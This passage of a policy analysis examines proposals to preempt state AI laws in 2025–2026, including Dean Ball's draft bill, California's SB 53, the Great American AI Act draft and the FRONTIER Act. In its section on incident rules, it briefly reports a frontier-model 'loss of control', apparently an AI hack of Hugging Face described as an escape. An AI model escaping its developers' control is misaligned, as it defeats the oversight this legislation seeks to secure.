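SB 53, which was already law when Ball published his bill, requires developers to disclose safety assessments, so its publication duties fall within the third subject area. Whether California could keep enforcing them depends on the word "new". If it refers to obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, SB 53 would survive, and "enforce" would only stop states from applying laws they had passed despite the ban. If it refers to any obligation beyond what general law already required, California would have to suspend these duties for three years. Ball's summary supports the first reading because it mentions only laws that states enact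 during the period, but the bill's stated aim of preventing a patchwork of state laws supports the second.

SB 53's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive on either reading, since it is not a disclosure mandate. It is less clear whether the law's incident reporting requirement would survive. The examples of disclosure mandates in Ball's bill concern a system's use, capabilities, limitations and assessments, and an accident report fits none of them well, but the list is not exhaustive.

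Under the bill, a state could forbid employers to use a discriminatory hiring model, because an employer is a user, but it could not pass a new law forbidding developers to release one. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, put duties on both groups, so a court would have to separate the duties of developers from those of users. The bill also counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the resulting version. An employer that trained a purchased model on its own hiring records could therefore argue that section 6 protected this training from new state rules, though not its later use of the model to reject applicants.

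The easiest case is rules for therapists. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that states may regulate how mental health professionals use AI, and the bill's text supports him. A licensing board could forbid therapists to let a chatbot choose a treatment. Rules that don't involve a therapist are harder to classify. If a state required every chatbot to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, it would call this a rule about deployment, since OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public as well as developing it. OpenAI could reply that it had to retrain the model to comply. The outcome might depend on whether OpenAI could comply by adding a simple filter to the finished product.

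A state limit on bioweapon-related capabilities would probably survive, because weapons are not among the four subjects. A state could forbid developers to release a model that gives expert help in making a pathogen. This is surprising, because Ball's 2024 draft was aimed at state control over models themselves. It also conflicts with his essay, where he writes that states may not require developers to change their systems simply to serve customers in the state. Ball condemns state rules on model design in the bill's opening findings, and a developer might ask a court to infer a wider ban from them. But a list of four subjects suggests that Congress meant to leave the others alone. The state might still be unable to make the developer publish tests showing that it had complied, because that requirement would be a disclosure mandate.

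### Whether lawsuits can fill the gap

Ball accepts a pause in state legislation partly because he expects courts to compensate people harmed by AI. He contrasts AI with internet platforms, which Section 230, a federal statute, largely shields from liability for what their users post. In his view, plaintiffs can already sue AI developers under ordinary law, so states do not need new accountability statutes.

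His bill does little to secure this. It leaves Section 230 unchanged, so courts would still decide whether it covers a chatbot's answers. Under Section 4 of the bill, judges would consider how the developer distributed the model and who had practical and legal control over it when the harm occurred. For example, a company that hosts its own chatbot can monitor it and shut it down, while a company that published a model for download usually cannot. The section creates no presumption in either direction. That makes it much milder than the 2024 draft, but much thinner than the framework for judges that Ball had called for in August.

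Section 6 would probably not block lawsuits. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a clause displacing "a law or regulation" on boat safety did not block claims under common law, which judges develop through their decisions. Ball's clause uses nearly the same words. A developer could still invoke the proviso that denies protection to laws imposing duties on model development, because a verdict that faults a model's training arguably imposes such a duty.

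If lawsuits do survive, courts can use them to impose the kind of rules that section 6 forbids. Adam Raine's parents asked the court to make OpenAI verify users' ages, add parental controls, end conversations about suicide methods and submit to quarterly audits. During the learning period, a California judge might order all of this, although the California legislature could not newly require OpenAI to retrain its models for the same purpose. Tort law also differs between states. An article in Lawfare describes it as the closely related bodies of law of the 50 states, so developers would still face a patchwork of rules that they could not know in advance.

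Compensation also works better for some harms than for others. It works best in cases like Raine, where there is an identifiable victim and a record of the conversations. A rejected job applicant usually needs a civil rights statute instead, and may find it easier to sue the employer than the developer. After a catastrophe, the company responsible may not have enough money to cover the damage. A company with $2 billion in assets that causes $20 billion in damage can pay at most a tenth of it.

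Legal scholars disagree about whether negligence, the usual basis for such lawsuits, is appropriate for AI. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that its flexibility suits general-purpose models and that it takes better account of the benefits of risky work, though he acknowledges that most scholarship on AI liability has been hostile to it. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* favors the stricter rule that courts apply to unusually dangerous activities, under which victims do not have to prove carelessness.

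Under negligence law, victims have to prove that the developer was careless, and outsiders rarely know what happened inside a laboratory. Ball's disclosure duties would help, because a published safety framework gives the victim's lawyers a standard that the developer set for itself. Because lawyers can use the framework this way, developers also have a reason to promise as little as possible in it.

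### Preempting before the rules are settled

In his essay, Ball cites Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who holds that preemption works best where people broadly agree on the right rules. Ball concedes that no such agreement exists on AI, and writes that it is hard to know which state laws to displace before the country knows what it wants to do.

Ball proposes to go ahead because he thinks the alternative is worse. Even if state laws never conflict, he argues, their number and variety will distract developers and eventually limit the technology, and it will be a matter of luck whether those limits are wise. He suspects that some of the pressure for state AI laws comes from states that wanted to regulate social media, ran into constitutional barriers and turned to AI instead.

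But if nobody yet knows which rules are wise, that is also a reason to let some states try them. Bullock made this point against the ten-year moratorium. When states cannot regulate, Congress and the courts cannot learn from experience which state rules help and which are only a burden. Ball's learning period has the same problem on a smaller scale. Congress could study the new disclosures, the lawsuits and state rules on the use of AI, but for three years it would see no new state experiments with developers' duties in the four areas.

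Bullock was nonetheless fairly positive about the bill. He took no position on whether the trade was good policy, but he thought the bill struck roughly the right balance and defined the laws it would displace much better than other public proposals had. He suggested narrowing the mental health category, which he considered far too broad, and guessed that Ball had really meant laws on AI systems that provide therapy. He also thought that three years might be too long and two might work better, since the public had not yet seen ChatGPT three years earlier.

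In October 2025, Ball wrote only that state laws "may result in a patchwork", but by January 2026 he was calling his update on state legislation *The AI Patchwork Emerges*. OpenAI, where he now works, is one of the few companies that would have to make both disclosures his draft bill requires.

The main House bill of 2026 shares part of Ball's design. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes a law that also ties coverage to research spending and gives developers a single national standard. Unlike Ball's draft, it requires independent audits, and its national standard covers transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk.

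## How much state law to displace: the federal proposals of 2026

Ball proposed giving developers a pause on some state laws in exchange for disclosure. The White House tried to restrain the states while asking developers for very little. That approach produced no statute, and by the summer of 2026 two members of the House were drafting legislation with an exchange much like Ball's.

### The White House asks for preemption

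In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). That month, Republicans in Congress tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, according to Bullock. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Under the order, a Justice Department task force would challenge state AI laws in court, and states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would lose some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Senate had tried a similar funding condition in June 2025.

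Congress can override state laws with a preemption clause, but the president cannot do so by executive order. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Congress had passed no general AI statute that a state law could conflict with.

The White House therefore went back to Congress, publishing a legislative framework on March 20, 2026 that proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Proskauer noted that the framework followed the December order and also covered child safety, copyright and liability protections. The framework was closer to the moratorium than to Amodei's or Ball's proposals, because it put preemption first and called for light federal duties.

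A bill outside the budget process needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and by Bullock's count Republicans would have to win over seven Democrats. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, concluded that preemption would require bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed to work with him after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities. On June 4, 2026, they released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which was 269 pages long according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

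The draft took most of its disclosure duties from California's SB 53, with the same $500 million revenue threshold and 15-day deadline for incident reports. Those reports would go to the Commerce Department's CAISI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office.

The largest addition was a system of licensed auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. Each large developer would have to hire one to check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. CAISI, which until then had mainly evaluated models and written voluntary guidance, would license the auditors and could revoke their licenses. CAISI's budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

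Federal rules of this kind could fix a weakness in the state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare, general framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum standard for these frameworks. Bullock sees a similar weakness in Illinois, where developers will choose and pay their auditors, giving auditors a reason to compete on leniency. A federal license that auditors could lose would discourage that.

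In exchange, for three years states could not establish, continue in effect or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The words "continue in effect" plainly cover existing statutes, which Ball's draft left unclear. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override state laws such as the Illinois act. Trahan's office, however, wrote that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, meaning that it would replace them with a national standard. State attorneys general could still sue under that standard, whereas Ball's draft left enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission.

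### What "specifically regulating" would reach

No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so Bullock compared it with phrases that courts have already interpreted. "Relating to" is much broader and covers any state law with a connection to the subject. "Expressly regulates", from the federal law on junk email, is narrower, because a court only has to look at what the state law names in its text. Bullock places the draft's phrase between the two and expects courts to apply a functional test, based on what a state law does in practice.

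His main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, but a federal statute barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. The ban's defenders argued that it regulated sales, not slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by phrasing it as a ban on selling the meat.

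The same reasoning would apply to a state that let developers train models however they wished but banned the sale of any model trained without a certain safety test. The ban would apply only to sales, but developers would have to change how they trained their models to comply.

The analogy has limits, some of which Bullock acknowledges. The meat statute's preemption clause is broader than the draft's. The draft also expressly protects state laws on "post-development activities", and its word "specifically" would add little if affecting development in any way were enough to preempt a state law. Bullock accepts that some laws that merely affect development would survive. His prediction concerns laws that mainly regulate development, or that a company can realistically obey only by changing how it develops a model.

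On that reading, the draft would displace far more than the three frontier laws. Trahan's office listed two others, California's AB 2013 and SB 942. AB 2013 requires developers of any size to post summaries of their training data, and SB 942 requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. The draft would displace AB 2013 entirely and SB 942 in part. Federal law would then not require small developers to disclose anything about their training data, and watermarking standards would become voluntary.

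Bullock thinks the draft would also almost certainly preempt a provision of TRAIGA, a Texas law, that forbids developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office wrote that laws on such material would survive because they apply generally. That is true of an ordinary criminal ban on producing or possessing it, but the Texas provision singles out AI development. Bullock thinks the same of Colorado's SB 189, the lighter law that replaced the state's AI Act, and of some California privacy rules on automated decisions.

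Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, one of a group of child safety laws that place duties on companies operating chatbots, is harder to classify. If an operator can comply by adding a filter or an age check, the law regulates deployment and stays in force. If the operator can comply only by retraining or fine-tuning the model, the law may be displaced. A change in the technology could therefore change the law's status without any change in the statute. Representative Erin Houchin, a supporter of the draft, said it preserved states' ability to protect children (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026), but Bullock's reading makes that doubtful.

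### The case for one-to-one preemption

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written. He proposes one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces only state laws on subjects that the new federal law regulates. For example, a federal law on transparency and whistleblowers would displace the matching parts of SB 53 but leave chatbot laws in force.

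One reason is that nobody can yet tell which AI problems are local. Bullock compares AI with electricity, which American homes began to use in the 1880s. If Congress had taken over all regulation of electricity then, federal officials would have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines. Instead, Congress, the states and the courts divided the work over decades, as the industry changed.

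Bullock is more worried about the draft's effect on future state laws than on existing ones. He expects states to pass stronger laws between 2027 and 2029 as the risks become harder to deny, and the draft would block those that regulate development. The three-year limit helps only if Congress acts again in time or lets the clause expire.

There is also a political reason. Child safety groups have influence in both parties, and supporting the draft would have meant risking state protections for a bill with no child safety rules of its own. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said in the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock thought most of the AI safety community, and some child safety advocates, would support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly displaced only the three frontier laws.

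However, one-to-one preemption has a drawback for developers. If Congress takes over safety disclosure, a state that wants to restrain AI companies can regulate training data instead. Bullock answers that Congress can later preempt each new category, once it understands it. This works only if Congress can pass AI laws regularly, and he himself observes that states have found them much easier to pass.

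Industry complained that the draft displaced too little state law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. A clause limited to model development would leave in place most rules for employers, hospitals or political campaigns. Connecticut's SB 5, which CCIA asked the governor to veto in May 2026, requires employers to tell the state whether mass layoffs are related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Because that duty falls on employers, the draft would not displace it.

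CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Roughly $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if those assumptions are right, a clause that leaves most laws on the use of AI in place could produce only part of the saving.

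### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan answered their critics on July 23, 2026, by introducing a much narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They left out the draft's sections on jobs, education and research, and rewrote the preemption clause.

| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating" model development | Those imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting |
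| Duration of preemption | Three years | No expiry date |
| State child safety laws | Uncertain where compliance requires retraining | Expressly preserved |
| Whistleblowers | Federal protection for reporting violations of federal AI law | No federal protection; state protections appear to survive |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Main regulator | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
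| Emergency power to suspend a model | None | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a developer to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor once it has spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months and earned more than $50 million in the same period. The spending figure and the period match those in Ball's proposal. Developers in a third tier, with $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, must also hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

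The bill's rules on incidents are stronger than those in the state laws it would displace. "Loss of control" of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report its July hack of Hugging Face within 72 hours. Houchin cited that escape in Representative Jay Obernolte's release as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

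The preemption clause displaces state law roughly to the extent that the federal law replaces it. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as matching the functions that the federal law takes over, and names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. Texas could keep its ban on developing systems for child abuse material, and Idaho could keep its chatbot law. Because the three subjects the clause covers do not include limits on what a model may do, a state could even forbid the release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities, though it could not require the developer to obtain a certificate before release.

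The match is imperfect in several places, and most of the mismatches favor developers:

- The bill bars new state rules on reporting "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", while the federal duty covers only critical incidents at frontier developers. A state might be unable to require reports when a chatbot contributes to an adult's suicide, although no federal rule would require them either.
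- A laboratory with no revenue escapes the duty to publish a safety framework, however much it spends. Ball had set his threshold with such a company, Safe Superintelligence, in mind. Under the FRONTIER Act neither Washington nor, in future, a state could make such a company publish one.
- Preemption would begin on enactment, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. California might have to stop enforcing its framework duty months before the federal one applied.
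- Licensed verification organizations would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This displaces state negligence law outside the preemption clause, on a point where Bullock had counted the threat of lawsuits as a restraint on lenient auditors in Illinois.

The bill also repeats the problem with the word "new" in Ball's draft. It says states may not "adopt or enforce" laws imposing "new substantive obligations", which is Ball's phrase. The sponsors clearly intend to displace SB 53, but California could argue that Congress meant to spare existing obligations, because the June draft covered laws "continuing in effect" and the July bill dropped those words.

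The bill's lack of an expiry date drew the sharpest criticism. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill was "permanently tying the hands of states on AI laws". Unlike Ball's learning period, the clause gives developers no reason to return to Congress and negotiate again. The Under Secretary may also raise the thresholds but not lower them. If a higher spending threshold exempted a company from its federal framework duty, states still could not impose a new one.

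The group also objected that developers would decide for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits justified its release. An outside organization would review that decision at the largest companies, but the bill does not expressly require them to adopt the organization's recommendations. The Commerce Secretary could step in only when the danger was imminent. That power might be too narrow to justify preemption under the test Anthropic set in June, when it asked for federal rules as strong as the strongest in its own framework.

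### From ceiling to floor

On November 19, after Democrats had won a House majority in the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of revisions that turned the clause into what she called "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast reported that state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Amodei had come to favor the same approach that month. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

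A federal floor displaces very little state law. If the 72-hour deadline stays in the bill, it would displace California's 15-day deadline. But a developer that met the federal deadline would already have the information California requires, so it would avoid only a second filing. If New York shortened its own deadline to 48 hours, the developer would have to meet that too. A floor leaves in place the strict state laws, which are the ones companies fear most.

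Industry therefore objects that a federal law that doesn't make the rules uniform adds another regulator to the existing ones. This is largely correct about the compliance burden, but it is a weaker argument against the law itself. A federal floor would give people in states without a frontier law the same minimum protection as Californians, and would give the federal government expertise that Bullock considers urgent.

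The revised clause would also need a test for "more protective", and it is not obvious which test to choose. A state might require audits twice a year but let developers redact more of the results than federal law does. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or provision by provision. Under the second approach, the developer would have to follow the state's audit schedule and the federal limits on redaction.

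### The outlook in December 2026

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will have a House majority in the next Congress. They have less reason than before to accept a ceiling, but they will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

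The White House has changed its position somewhat since March. Bullock describes an executive order that created a voluntary program for testing models' hacking abilities before release. On June 12 the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. No statute had been written for such a case, and Anthropic received no hearing beforehand.

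That episode suggests that Congress could offer developers protection from sudden federal orders instead of preemption. Under the July bill, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency procedure. The developer would get written reasons, a hearing within weeks and eventually review by a court. If the revised bill keeps this section, companies might accept a floor in exchange. But Trump would have to sign a bill that limited his own freedom to act and no longer gave him the single national standard he asked for.
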